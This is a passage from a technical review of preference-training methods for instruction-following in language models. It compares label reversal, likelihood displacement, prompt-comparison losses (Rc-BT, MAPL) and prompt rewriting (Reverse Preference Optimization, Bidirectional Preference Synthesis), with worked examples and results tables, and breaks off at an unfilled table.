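The closest evidence comes from *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, where the IFBench score rose until there were about 20 reversed pairs for every 100 ordinary ones, then fell below its starting point at 30. IFBench measures compliance with instructions, so this result doesn't show how the reversed pairs affected semantic quality.

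Wang and colleagues propose a loss that gives little weight to pairs the model ranks very differently from the label, since those labels are often wrong. It beat ordinary DPO at every noise level they tried. But it would be risky with LIFT or M-LIFT, because it can't distinguish correctly reversed pairs from mislabeled ones until the model has learned to take the instructions into account. When the loss is set to assume that one label in three is wrong, a pair with a margin of −3 gets a gradient of 0.04, compared with 0.95 under the standard loss. The pairs most useful for learning the instructions would therefore have almost no effect on training.

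### Effects on other prompts

Unlike the two-weight model, a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training the network to prefer the 120-word answer under a 150-word limit can also make that answer, and others like it, more likely when there is no limit. The original pairs counteract this effect, which is a good reason to keep them in the training data.

But the same argument is also a reason to include reversed pairs. If a decent response appears only as the rejected one, training may make it less likely under prompts where it would be right. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* adds reversed pairs for this reason, and its experiment with rejected responses that fit another prompt supports the idea. So shared parameters don't settle the dispute, but they are a reason to balance the two kinds of pair.

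### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also lower answer quality when no labels are reversed, because the chosen response can become less likely even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse.

In their simplest experiment, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. In a more realistic experiment, they used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test data.

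Displacement is strongest when the chosen and rejected responses are similar in the model's internal representation. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the vector that the model computes at each token, or piece of a word. If S_w is the sum of these vectors for the chosen response and S_l the sum for the rejected one, then

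CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

A higher score means more displacement. Swapping the labels leaves the first term unchanged but replaces the subtracted ‖S_w‖² with ‖S_l‖². Longer responses have more vectors to add, so their sums are usually larger. In LIFT's reversed pairs, the shorter response is always labeled as preferred, so the subtracted term is usually smaller and the score higher.

For example, if each word of the houseplant answers is one token, and the two answers' average vectors each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the score with the original label is 0.8 × 180 × 120 − 180² = −15,120. Reversing the label raises it to 0.8 × 180 × 120 − 120² = 2,880. These scores are calculated from the formula, not measured on LIFT data, but they suggest that reversing a length pair may increase displacement even if the model interprets the limit perfectly.

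There is also some evidence that reversed pairs can help. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, training without reversed pairs made the chosen responses less likely than they were under the reference model, while training with them kept those responses more likely. The reversed pairs mostly concerned format and wording, not length.

If a DPO model gives worse answers after training on reversed pairs, the cause may be displacement rather than the reversed human preference. Testing a reward model on the same data helps show which is responsible, because a reward model doesn't distribute probability over responses. Developers can also remove the pairs with the highest CHES scores, which prevented the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

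### Hard limits and soft wishes

Even a model that takes every instruction into account will learn the wrong thing if the user would disagree with the label. A reversed label is right if breaking the instruction hurts the user more than the higher quality helps. This is always true when the instruction sets a hard limit. If a web form accepts only 150 words, a 180-word answer is useless, however good it is. But someone who asks for "about 150 words" has a looser preference, and would probably take 160 good words over 120 poor ones.

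Yuan and colleagues treat every limit as hard in both training and testing, so a response that exceeds the limit loses automatically. If two responses both comply, a model judge compares them using the original request without the limit. M-LIFT is stricter, because a response can lose for breaking one trivial instruction out of several. For both methods, the weight on compliance has to exceed the largest difference in quality in the data.

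The model can't learn from either method that some instructions matter less than others. A developer could word some limits strictly ("no more than") and others loosely ("about"), and reverse the label for a small overshoot only when the wording is strict.

Factual errors are a harder problem. Suppose someone asks, "Can I give my dog grapes? Answer in at most ten words." One response, "Yes, a few grapes are a fine treat for dogs", meets the limit but is dangerous. The other correctly warns that grapes can cause kidney failure, but takes 21 words. A program that checks only the limit would choose the first. Hardly any user would, even with a hard limit, because harmful advice is worse than an answer that is too long. The user wants a short, correct answer, such as "No, grapes can poison dogs", but the pair doesn't contain one.

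A developer can write that third response or drop the pair. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* uses a teacher model to exclude responses with factual, mathematical or logical errors before reversing any labels. LIFT and M-LIFT have no such check, but errors this serious are probably uncommon in their training pairs, which consist of the two answers that people ranked highest. On a dataset that pairs good answers with bad ones, the same program would reward bad answers much more often, so the losses that Sun and colleagues measured for M-LIFT may understate the harm.

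## Training on comparisons between prompts

A developer can teach a model about added instructions without marking a worse response as better, by comparing how well one response fits two prompts. The 120-word houseplant answer fits "Answer in at most 150 words" better than "Answer in at most 100 words", even if its advice is poor. This comparison doesn't rank two responses, so it can't contradict the annotators. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* that ordinary preference data misses part of what people prefer because it compares responses only within one fixed context.

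### One response, two prompts

Cai and colleagues call their version the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT). The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula fixes a prompt and gives the probability that one response beats another. Rc-BT fixes a response y and gives the probability that a prompt x_w beats another prompt x_l:

p(x_w beats x_l | y) = σ(r(x_w, y) − r(x_l, y))

The reward model itself stays the same, and only the training examples change. Each original pair gives two prompt comparisons, both between the original prompt and a copy with a length limit:

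- For the chosen response, a program adds a limit that the response breaks. The original prompt wins.
- For the rejected response, the program adds a limit that the response meets. The prompt with the limit wins.

In the houseplant example, the 180-word answer should score higher without the limit "using 150 words or less" than with it, and the 120-word answer should score higher with the limit than without it. Cai and colleagues train on these comparisons together with the original pairs.

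The training data need both kinds of comparison. If they contain only the first kind, the prompt with a limit always loses, and a model can fit the data by lowering its score whenever a prompt contains a limit. Cai and colleagues observed this drop in scores even when the response met the limit. Four reward models trained on only one kind picked the response that met a length limit in 33% to 46% of cases, which is worse than guessing. When trained on both kinds, they picked it in 85% to 93% of cases.

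Rc-BT was designed mainly to reduce length bias, the tendency of reward models to score longer responses higher. Cai and colleagues found that the choices of ordinary reward models depend little on the prompt. When they replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", six models still made the same choice in 88% to 92% of pairs. One 1.5-billion-parameter model ranked 96% of pairs correctly when the chosen response was at least 100 words longer than the rejected one, but only 9% when it was at least 100 words shorter.

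### Results for length

To test quality separately from length, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite held-out responses so that the better one was longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. Twenty volunteers judged ten of these pairs each and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. The ranges below cover six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Picks the better response | Picks the response that meets the limit |
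|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 54–61% | 49–53% |
| Original pairs and Rc-BT comparisons | 70–73% | 85–93% |

Cai and colleagues also trained four of the models on versions of their extended LIFT with only reversed or only unreversed labels. On average, the models picked the better response in 57.6% of pairs after training with reversed labels, 59.2% with unreversed labels, and 58.6% without any length data. With Rc-BT, the same four models averaged 71.0%. Avoiding reversal therefore made only a small difference by itself, and most of the improvement must come from something else in Rc-BT.

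It may partly come from the human labels. In the Rc-BT data, the plain prompt beats the prompt with a length limit for every chosen response and loses to it for every rejected one. Training therefore raises the plain-prompt scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones, which repeats the original label. A model could fit these comparisons by recognising good responses, without counting words. The length results show that the models learned more than this, because both responses in that test were rewrites of the same chosen response. A developer could separate the two effects by adding the opposite comparisons, with limits that the chosen response meets and limits that the rejected one breaks.

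Cai and colleagues also tested how the reward models responded to changing length limits. They took pairs in which the chosen response was shorter and raised the maximum length step by step. The margin should grow once only the chosen response fits, then return to its original value once both fit. The margins of two Rc-BT models followed this pattern. The LIFT models' margins also rose and fell, but did not return to their starting values.

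The gain was smaller when the training data came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Rc-BT then improved accuracy in choosing the better response by only 3 to 6 percentage points. On the original dataset, two models still achieved 61% and 64% of the full gain with only 40% of the new comparisons.

For DPO, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often the trained model won on prompts without added limits, with ties not counted as wins:

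| Model | Ordinary DPO | Extended LIFT | DPO with Rc-BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 33.5% | 31.7% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 28.4% | 25.7% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 46.3% | 40.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 42.5% | 47.9% | 64.3% |

These results probably overstate the difference in quality. Cai and colleagues told the judge to value conciseness, and the Rc-BT models' answers were 13% to 60% shorter than those of ordinary DPO models. The LIFT models were also easy to beat. When the prompts set maximum lengths averaging 180 words, one LIFT model's answers averaged about 7 words, which suggests that its training had gone wrong.

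### Several instructions

Sun and colleagues, mostly the same team, then extended the idea to prompts with several instructions. Their method, Multi-level Aware Preference Learning (MAPL), uses the same instruction-writing functions as M-LIFT but never reverses a label. Its loss adds two new terms to the ordinary reward-model loss.

The first new loss compares prompts. Unlike in Rc-BT, both prompts contain added instructions, and a program accepts a comparison in only two cases:

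- The response meets every instruction in one prompt and breaks at least one in the other.
- The response meets at least one instruction in one prompt and none in the other.

Sun and colleagues discard everything else as undecidable. If a response meets two of three instructions in one prompt and one of three in the other, the first prompt isn't necessarily the better fit, because the one instruction met in the second could matter more than the two met in the first.

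MAPL makes one comparison for the chosen response and one for the rejected response, so that neither gets special treatment. Writing x_w¹ and x_l¹ for the better and worse prompts for the chosen response, and x_w² and x_l² for those of the rejected response, the loss is

L₁ = −log σ(r(x_w¹, y_w) − r(x_l¹, y_w)) − log σ(r(x_w², y_l) − r(x_l², y_l))

MAPL's description says that the program picks one of the two acceptable cases at random for each response, but its pseudocode always uses the first case for the chosen response and the second for the rejected one. With the pseudocode, the better prompt always suits the chosen response completely but may suit the rejected one only partly, so compliance again goes together with quality. A reimplementation would do better to follow the description.

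The second new loss compares margins. Let m(x) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) be the margin between the two responses under prompt x. The program writes two more prompts:

- Under x⁺, the chosen response meets every added instruction and the rejected response breaks at least one. The margin should be larger than under the original prompt.
- Under x⁻, the chosen response meets none of the added instructions and the rejected response meets at least one. The margin should be smaller.

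If both responses meet only some of the instructions, Sun and colleagues again discard the example. The loss is

L₂ = −log σ(m(x⁺) − m(x)) − log σ(m(x) − m(x⁻))

The comparison between prompts uses the Bradley-Terry probability p that the chosen response wins. Log(p / (1 − p)) equals the margin, which is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward. Subtracting one prompt's margin from the other's therefore compares how strongly the model prefers the chosen response under each prompt.

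### A worked example

Take the two houseplant answers again, of which only the longer mentions drainage and only the shorter has four bullet points. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Prompt | 180-word answer (chosen) | 120-word answer (rejected) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "How do I repot a houseplant?" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A: plain prompt, "at least 150 words", "use the word 'drainage'" | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
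| B: plain prompt, "at most 150 words", "exactly four bullet points" | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

MAPL would draw new instructions for each comparison, but prompts A and B are enough to show all of them:

| Comparison | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair: chosen against rejected | 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Chosen response: A against B | 3.0 − 1.4 = 1.6 | 0.18 |
| Rejected response: B against A | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.31 |
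| Margins: A against plain | 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8 | 0.15 |
| Margins: plain against B | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.37 |

Every difference is positive, so the model ranks everything as MAPL requires, even though it still ranks the 180-word answer above the 120-word one under prompt B. That ranking would be a mistake under M-LIFT, which would label the 120-word answer the winner under B, giving a margin of −0.2 and a loss of 0.80.

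However, MAPL allows the preference to reverse under B, and its loss even falls when that happens. If the margin under B fell from 0.2 to −1, the last loss in the table would drop from 0.37 to 0.13, because nothing in L₂ stops the margin at zero. Sun and colleagues are right that no label contradicts the annotators, but the trained model may still prefer the rejected response under B. This is desirable if the limit is hard. In the earlier example about feeding grapes to a dog, it would be a mistake. MAPL makes that mistake less likely than M-LIFT does, but doesn't rule it out.

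The two halves of L₂ also change the plain margin in opposite directions. In the example, the comparison with A lowers it with a gradient of magnitude 0.14, and the comparison with B raises it with a gradient of magnitude 0.31. A developer who used only prompts like A would therefore weaken the model's preference for good answers on plain prompts, and only the original pairs would counteract this.

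### What each loss constrains

The two-weight model from the previous section, where w stands for quality and c for compliance, shows how prompt comparisons differ from label reversal. If the model ignores an added instruction, M-LIFT's reversed pair pushes w down. A prompt comparison has the same response on both sides, so the response's quality cancels. In L₂, the margins are w + c, w and w − c, so their differences depend only on c. If the model ignores the instruction, these differences are all zero and so is the gradient on w, which removes the ceiling on the quality margin.

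A slightly more general model shows what can still go wrong. Suppose the score has three parts:

r(x, y) = a(y) + b(x) + f(x, y)

Here a(y) depends only on the response (its length, for instance), b(x) depends only on the prompt, and f(x, y) measures how well they fit together. The losses then constrain different parts:

| Comparison | Response-only part a(y) | Prompt-only part b(x) | Fit f(x, y) |
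|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses, same prompt | remains | cancels | remains |
| Two prompts, same response | cancels | remains | remains |
| Two margins (L₂) | cancels | cancels | remains |

Ordinary training can reward length because a(y), the part of the reward that depends only on the response, does not cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Comparing prompts for the same response cancels a(y) but leaves b(x), the part that depends only on the prompt, so a model can lower the loss by changing b(x). Those changes do not help in RLHF, which compares responses to the same prompt, because b(x) adds the same amount to each response's reward.

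MAPL's data contain such a shortcut. Because its functions fit each instruction to the response, prompts that require at least 20 words will usually win and those that require at least 900 will usually lose, whatever the response. A model could learn to give easy instructions high scores without using the response. Sun and colleagues' own test of instruction-following in reward models uses the same kind of comparison, so it can't rule this out, but Cai and colleagues' length test can because it compares two responses to the same prompt.

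A developer could weaken the shortcut by using each pair of prompts in both directions, as in the worked example, where A beats B for the 180-word answer and B beats A for the 120-word answer. If the model added 5 points to every score under A, the first difference would grow from 1.6 to 6.6, but the second would fall from 1 to −4, and the total loss would be much higher. The two differences add up to m(A) − m(B), which doesn't depend on b(x). MAPL doesn't systematically use pairs in both directions, because it generates new instructions for each response.

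### The missing term in DPO

DPO has a prompt-only term of its own, β log Z(x). For a prompt comparison, the difference in reward is

β log(π(y | x_w) / π_ref(y | x_w)) − β log(π(y | x_l) / π_ref(y | x_l)) + β(log Z(x_w) − log Z(x_l))

and the last term does not cancel. L₂ avoids the problem, because each margin compares two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) cancels inside each margin before the subtraction, so MAPL's DPO version of L₂ follows directly from the usual derivation.

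For prompt comparisons, Cai and colleagues change the problem that DPO solves. Instead of a model that writes a response to a given prompt, they consider one that produces a prompt for a given response. It maximises the reward minus β times the distance from the reference model's distribution over prompts. The solution has the same form as before, with the roles exchanged:

r(x, y) = β log(π(x | y) / π_ref(x | y)) + β log Z(y)

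Now the unknown term depends only on the response, which is the same on both sides, so it cancels. But a language model doesn't directly give π(x | y), the probability of a prompt after seeing the response. Cai and colleagues therefore use Bayes' theorem to write it as π(x, y) / π(y), where π(x, y) is the joint probability of the prompt and the response. The term π(y) also cancels, leaving

L = −log σ(β log(π(x_w, y) / π_ref(x_w, y)) − β log(π(x_l, y) / π_ref(x_l, y)))

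Sun and colleagues take over this formula for MAPL's first loss.

The algebra is correct if π(x, y) really is a joint probability. A language model can compute it by multiplying the probability of the prompt's text by the probability of the response after it. The loss then contains an extra term, β log(π(x) / π_ref(x)), for each prompt. This term turns out to supply what was missing. Suppose one language model is to satisfy both the ordinary DPO equation and the exchanged one. Its joint distribution must be

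π(x, y) = π_ref(x, y) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / C

where C is a constant. Adding up over all responses gives π(x) / π_ref(x) = Z(x) / C. The difference between the two prompts' log-ratios is therefore log Z(x_w) − log Z(x_l), exactly the term that did not cancel.

So the step holds, but for a model that also learns which prompts to write, and this makes the shortcut possible again. With β = 0.1, training could raise the log-probability of one prompt's text by 6 and lower the other's by 4, giving a margin of 1 without changing any response. The model would have learned that users are more likely to write "at least 20 words" than "at least 900 words".

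DPO code normally sums log-probabilities over only the response tokens, because the terms for a shared prompt cancel. When the comparison is between prompts, such code computes π(y | x) instead of π(x, y), and the derivation no longer applies. Neither team says which probability its code computes.

The error may be tolerable. Suppose the reward is 1 if a response meets the instructions and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1. The reference model meets the instructions in x_w 80% of the time and those in x_l 5% of the time. Then β log Z is about 0.98 for x_w and 0.70 for x_l. If a response meets only the instructions in x_w, its reward is 1 higher with x_w than with x_l, but the ideal model's response log-ratios, multiplied by β, differ by only 0.72. If the percentages were swapped, making x_w the harder prompt, they would differ by 1.28. In both cases the difference has the right sign but the wrong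 size. Counting only response tokens also avoids rewarding the model for learning which prompts are common, so this version may be more useful despite being less rigorous. An experiment comparing the two versions would be easy to run.

### MAPL's ablation and limits

Sun and colleagues tested the two parts of MAPL separately by training Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO and measuring compliance on IFEval. The first column of scores shows how often the model met every instruction in a prompt, and the second shows the share of all instructions that it met:

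| Training | Whole prompts | Single instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 49.26% | 59.13% |
| With prompt comparisons only | 56.25% | 65.99% |
| With margin comparisons only | 54.04% | 62.53% |
| With both | 57.54% | 66.11% |

Margin comparisons and prompt comparisons each helped, and prompt comparisons helped more, despite the doubts about their derivation. The results give little support to Sun and colleagues' description of the two as mutually reinforcing. Adding margin comparisons to prompt comparisons gained about seven prompts out of 541 and about one instruction. Training again with a different random seed could easily change the result by that much, and Sun and colleagues report only one run per setting.

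The ablation also doesn't show which part protects semantic quality, because IFEval measures only compliance. In principle, the margin comparisons are safer, because both kinds of shortcut cancel out in them. A developer who cares mostly about quality might use them alone and accept the lower compliance score.

Sun and colleagues name two limitations of MAPL. First, it needs more computation. For one original pair, ordinary training scores two combinations of prompt and response, and M-LIFT scores six. MAPL scores at least ten: two for the original pair, four for the prompt comparisons and four for the new margins. Second, MAPL works only with instructions that a program can check. It has no function for "write in a friendly tone", and they leave such instructions to future work.

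### Varying prompts and responses together

Two other methods also change the prompt but use a language model to write the data. They differ from Rc-BT and MAPL in what stays fixed within a comparison:

| Method | Fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Rc-BT | one response | the prompt, with or without a length limit |
| MAPL, first loss | one response | the added instructions |
| MAPL, second loss | two responses | the prompt, with or without added instructions |
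| Input-output preference optimization | the prompt or the response | the other one |
| Cross-Relational Preference Learning | the prompt | the response, with related prompts in other pairs |

Input-output preference optimization is the earliest of these. In *IOPO*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) train on preferences between outputs and between inputs at once. According to Li and colleagues, the method changes some of an instruction's constraints so that responses to the new version violate the original ones. If the original prompt asks for at most 150 words, the changed one might ask for more than 150. Each response then fits one prompt and fails the other, so the data can be used to compare two responses to the same prompt or two prompts for the same response. Zhang and colleagues trained on a new dataset of 120,000 examples and report improvements over ordinary DPO of 2.18% on test data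 of the same kind and 2.83% on other data.

Cross-Relational Preference Learning, which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, starts from the observation that opposites are only one way in which two instructions can be related. A teacher model rewrites one constraint at a time to produce three kinds of variant. For "at most 150 words", they could be:

- Containment: "at most 200 words", which accepts every response that the original accepts and some others. The relation can also run the other way, as with "at most 100 words".
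- Partial overlap: "between 100 and 200 words", which accepts some of the same responses.
- Disjoint: "more than 150 words", which accepts none of them.

The method then collects responses from each region. With the partly overlapping variant, an 80-word response meets only the original instruction, a 180-word response meets only the variant, and a 120-word response meets both. The 180-word response therefore loses to both others under the original prompt, and the 80-word response loses to both others under the variant.

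Every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels and ordinary DPO works. The drawback is that some labels reverse, as in M-LIFT, where the 80-word response is preferred to the 180-word one under one prompt but not under the other. Here, however, no annotator has ranked the responses. In the main DPO experiments, one strong model, DeepSeek V3.1, wrote the responses for specific instructions, so the two probably differ less in quality than a human-ranked pair does.

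Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,000 such pairs made from 433 IFEval prompts. On the other 108 IFEval prompts, the share of responses that met every instruction rose from 71.2% to 90.7%, while the best competing method reached 75.7%. The advantage was much smaller on IFBench, whose types of instruction don't occur in IFEval. The score there rose from 26.5% to 32.0%, and a competing method reached 31.3%. Much of the gain on IFEval therefore seems to come from practice with its types of instruction.

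All three kinds of variant contributed. Leaving out the disjoint ones lowered the IFEval score to 82.9%, and leaving out any other kind lowered it to between 84.3% and 85.9%. These are losses of about five to eight prompts out of 108. The model-written checks also worked better than their minimum standard would suggest. Compared with IFEval's official program on 108 responses, they accepted no response that broke an instruction, but they wrongly rejected 15 of the 81 that complied. These errors can still do harm, because a wrongly rejected response can end up on the losing side of a pair. All four of Li and colleagues' benchmarks measure instruction-following, and none measures answer quality on prompts without added constraints.

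## Writing a new prompt that fits a rejected response

A response that fails one request may be a good answer to another. Robotics researchers used this idea before it reached language models. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so a learner can store it as a correct example for that target. In a toy task of flipping bits to match a pattern, a standard learning algorithm solved patterns of at most 13 bits without such relabelled attempts and patterns of 50 bits with them.

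For a language model, the target is the prompt. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) rewrote the prompt when a model got a reasoning problem wrong. They changed "Generate a correct answer to this problem" to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" and trained the model on the new prompt with the same answer. Preference pairs allow more informative rewriting, because the new prompt can describe what the rejected response did right, so that it becomes the preferred response.

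### Turning broken instructions into their opposites

Reverse Preference Optimization, the constraint-reversing method of Huang and colleagues, does this mechanically. Suppose the prompt is "How do I repot a houseplant? Use at most 150 words, use the word 'drainage' and do not use bullet points." The 180-word answer meets the last two instructions. The 120-word answer, which has four bullet points and leaves out drainage, meets only the first. Reversal gives each response a prompt that it follows completely:

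| Instructions | 180-word answer meets | 120-word answer meets |
|---|---|---|
| Original: at most 150 words, "drainage", no bullet points | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| More than 150 words, "drainage", no bullet points | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| At most 150 words, no "drainage", bullet points | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The main advantage is that developers no longer need to find a flawless response. Huang and colleagues sampled five responses from an 8-billion-parameter model for each of 5,000 prompts. When a prompt had fewer than five instructions, the chosen response met them all in 59% of cases. When it had five or more, that figure fell to 23%. Having GPT-4o-mini refine the best response raised these figures to 81% and 28%. After reversal, every chosen response meets all the instructions, provided that the opposites are correct.

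The loss also asks for a larger margin when the two responses differ on more instructions:

L = −log σ(m − 0.05g)

Here m is the usual DPO margin, and g is the number of instructions that one response meets and the other breaks (3 in the example).

Huang and colleagues tested the method on SysBench, which measures how well a model follows a system prompt over five turns of conversation, and on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three turns. The scores are averages over each benchmark's measures:

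| Instruction-tuned model | SysBench, DPO | SysBench, with reversal | Multi-IF, DPO | Multi-IF, with reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 75.8 | 77.0 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

Reversal produces more pairs from the same responses, but the extra pairs don't explain the gain. With 5,000 pairs for each method, the 8-billion-parameter Llama followed the whole prompt in 70.9% of SysBench cases after reversal and 66.7% after ordinary DPO. Part of the gain comes from the extra term in the loss. Without that term, the same model's average SysBench score was 65.5, so reversal alone contributed about 3 of the 4.6 points.

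A language model writes the opposite instructions, and it makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues checked 500 by hand and found 85.2% perfect, 4.0% slightly wrong but acceptable and 8.4% unacceptable. The other 2.4% came from instructions with no usable opposite, such as "The target audience is high school girls". In one unacceptable case, the model changed an instruction to end with an exclamation mark into one to end with a period, so a reply that ends with a question mark breaks both. If the unacceptable and unusable cases are counted as failures, 10.8% of reversals fail. If failures are independent, a prompt with three reversed instructions is sound about 71% of the time.

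Even a correctly reversed instruction can be an unnatural request. One of their examples turns an instruction to clarify the topic into "the topic must be vague". Similarly, few people who want to repot a plant would forbid the word "drainage". Such prompts train a model on requests that it will rarely receive.

### Describing what the response achieved

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* avoids this problem by having a teacher model write a request that the failed response would answer well. The method (BPS for short) could turn the houseplant prompt into the last of these:

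| How to rewrite the prompt | New prompt for the 120-word answer |
|---|---|
| Delete the broken instructions | How do I repot a houseplant? Use at most 150 words. |
| Reverse the broken instructions | How do I repot a houseplant? Use at most 150 words, do not use the word "drainage" and use bullet points. |
| Describe what the response achieved | Give me a checklist of four bullet points for repotting a houseplant, in about 120 words. |

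Deleting the instructions that a response failed to follow can work in reinforcement learning, where each response is rewarded on its own. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses deletion this way. Deletion doesn't work in BPS, which pairs a failed response with a corrected one. The corrected response follows all the original instructions, so it also follows those that remain, and the shorter prompt gives no reason to prefer the failed response. BPS therefore forbids new prompts that only drop instructions.

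The method has six steps:

1. The student, a 4-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, answers 2,000 prompts from IFBench's training set three times each. Of these 6,000 responses, 3,420 meet some of their instructions but not all, and 2,428 of those meet at least half.
2. The teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a hint about what went wrong and what to keep. The student uses the hint to write a correction, which must meet every instruction. This gives 1,443 ordinary pairs, in which the correction beats the failed response under the original prompt.
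3. The teacher summarises what the failed response accomplished and decides whether its fault is mainly a mismatch with the instructions. If it contains false claims, unsafe advice or incomplete content, it can't win a reversed pair.
4. For the remaining failures, the teacher writes a new prompt. It has to read like a user's own request, without quoting the response or asking the model to copy it.
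5. In a separate call, the teacher checks that the failed response fully satisfies the new prompt and that the correction is clearly worse under it. Of 316 candidates, 282 pass.
6. The training set keeps both directions, 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reversed ones. Training then uses the standard DPO loss.

One original prompt asked which country has the world's largest clock and required an answer in Ukrainian, with "grandfather" as the first word and a postscript at the end. The student wrote that Russia is the largest country. The teacher then wrote a new prompt asking for the largest country by area, with similar rules about wording. For this new prompt, the answer about Russia is better than the corrected answer, which is about a clock in Mecca.

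In 153 of the 282 reversed pairs, the failed response had the wrong format or structure, and in 63 it broke a rule about particular words. Only 8 failed responses answered a different question.

Reversed pairs make up 16% of the BPS training set, compared with a third in M-LIFT. After filtering, only about 12% of the responses that met at least half of their instructions end up as winners.

### Ranking the same pair under two prompts

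The central test uses 146 cases that the researchers kept out of training. Each consists of a correction, a failed response and two prompts. A model should prefer the correction under the original prompt and the failed response under the new one. The researchers scored each response with the reward that DPO implies, averaged over tokens:

| Training data | Correct, original prompt | Correct, new prompt | Average margin, original prompt | Average margin, new prompt |
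|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 99.3% | 6.8% | 0.541 | −0.349 |
| With 282 ordinary pairs repeated | 99.3% | 6.8% | 0.517 | −0.334 |
| With 282 mechanically reversed pairs | 95.9% | 32.9% | 0.213 | −0.057 |
| BPS | 100% | 62.3% | 0.293 | 0.011 |

A positive margin means the right response scores higher. Before training, the model is identical to its reference model, so every margin is zero. The test therefore shows which way training shifted the model's preference, but not which response the model would write.

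Ordinary DPO was not trained on the new prompts, yet the preference under them moved the wrong way in 136 of the 146 cases. If it had learned only about the original prompts, its margins under the new ones would have stayed near zero, with about half on each side of zero.

The model's preference for the correction has two parts, one that is the same under both prompts and one that changes sign with the prompt. After ordinary DPO, the constant part is (0.541 + 0.349) / 2 ≈ 0.45 and the changing part is (0.541 − 0.349) / 2 ≈ 0.10, so the model mostly learned that the failed response is worse whatever the user asks for. The constant and changing parts are 0.14 and 0.08 with mechanical reversal, and 0.14 and 0.15 with BPS. Both methods remove most of the constant part, but only BPS makes the model more sensitive to the prompt than ordinary DPO does.

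Training without reversed pairs can also distort preferences. The rejected responses in this test are complete and truthful, and they lost under the original prompt mainly because they broke its instructions. Ordinary DPO still made the model favour them less under prompts that they fit, so the ordinary labels penalised good content, as Sun and colleagues worry reversed labels do.

DPO makes rejected responses much less likely. By step 60 of training, their average implied reward was −8.83, which with β = 0.1 means that their log-probability had fallen by about 88. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes this to the logarithm in the loss. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 1 changes its logarithm by only 0.7, while lowering one from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes it by 4.6, so the rejected response can dominate training. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), further lowering the probability of an already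 very unlikely response teaches the model little more about the preference, but can also make chosen and unrelated responses less likely.

It is unclear how much of this applies to other preference data. The corrections in BPS are rewrites of the failed responses, so each pair is probably very similar, and Razin and colleagues found that likelihood displacement was strongest for similar responses. Ordinary pairs of independent answers may cause less displacement.

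The distortion also depends on the kind of mistake. In 91 held-out cases where the failed response had the wrong format, ordinary DPO ranked 2 correctly under the new prompt and BPS ranked 65. In the 10 cases where the response answered a different question, ordinary DPO ranked 6 correctly. The researchers also adapted the method to function calls where the model had chosen the right function but a wrong argument, as if it had looked up the weather in London for someone who asked about Paris. Ordinary DPO ranked 75.9% of these cases correctly under the new request, and BPS ranked 82.4%. Models seem to detect a different topic or city much more easily than a different number of paragraphs.

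The main result held when the random seed or the test cases changed. Over three training runs with different seeds, accuracy under the new prompts averaged 8.0% for ordinary DPO and 65.5% for BPS. On 151 test cases that another model, Kimi K2.6, wrote and validated, accuracy was 9.3% for ordinary DPO and 61.6% for BPS.

Still, BPS mostly prevents damage. Its average margin under the new prompt is very close to zero, so training barely changed the original model's preference there. The BPS model correctly ranked only 75.9% of the 282 reversed pairs, even though they were in its training data. This may not be a serious weakness if the original model already handled the new prompts well, but the test can't show whether it did.

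### Later turns of a conversation

The repeated pairs in the table above rule out one explanation, that BPS helps only because it has more data. A second control keeps the reversed pairs but shuffles their new prompts, so that each pair gets a prompt written for a different one. The benchmark scores below measure compliance with instructions. All the trained models are from step 100 unless the table says otherwise:

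| Training | IFBench | IFEval | Multi-IF, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
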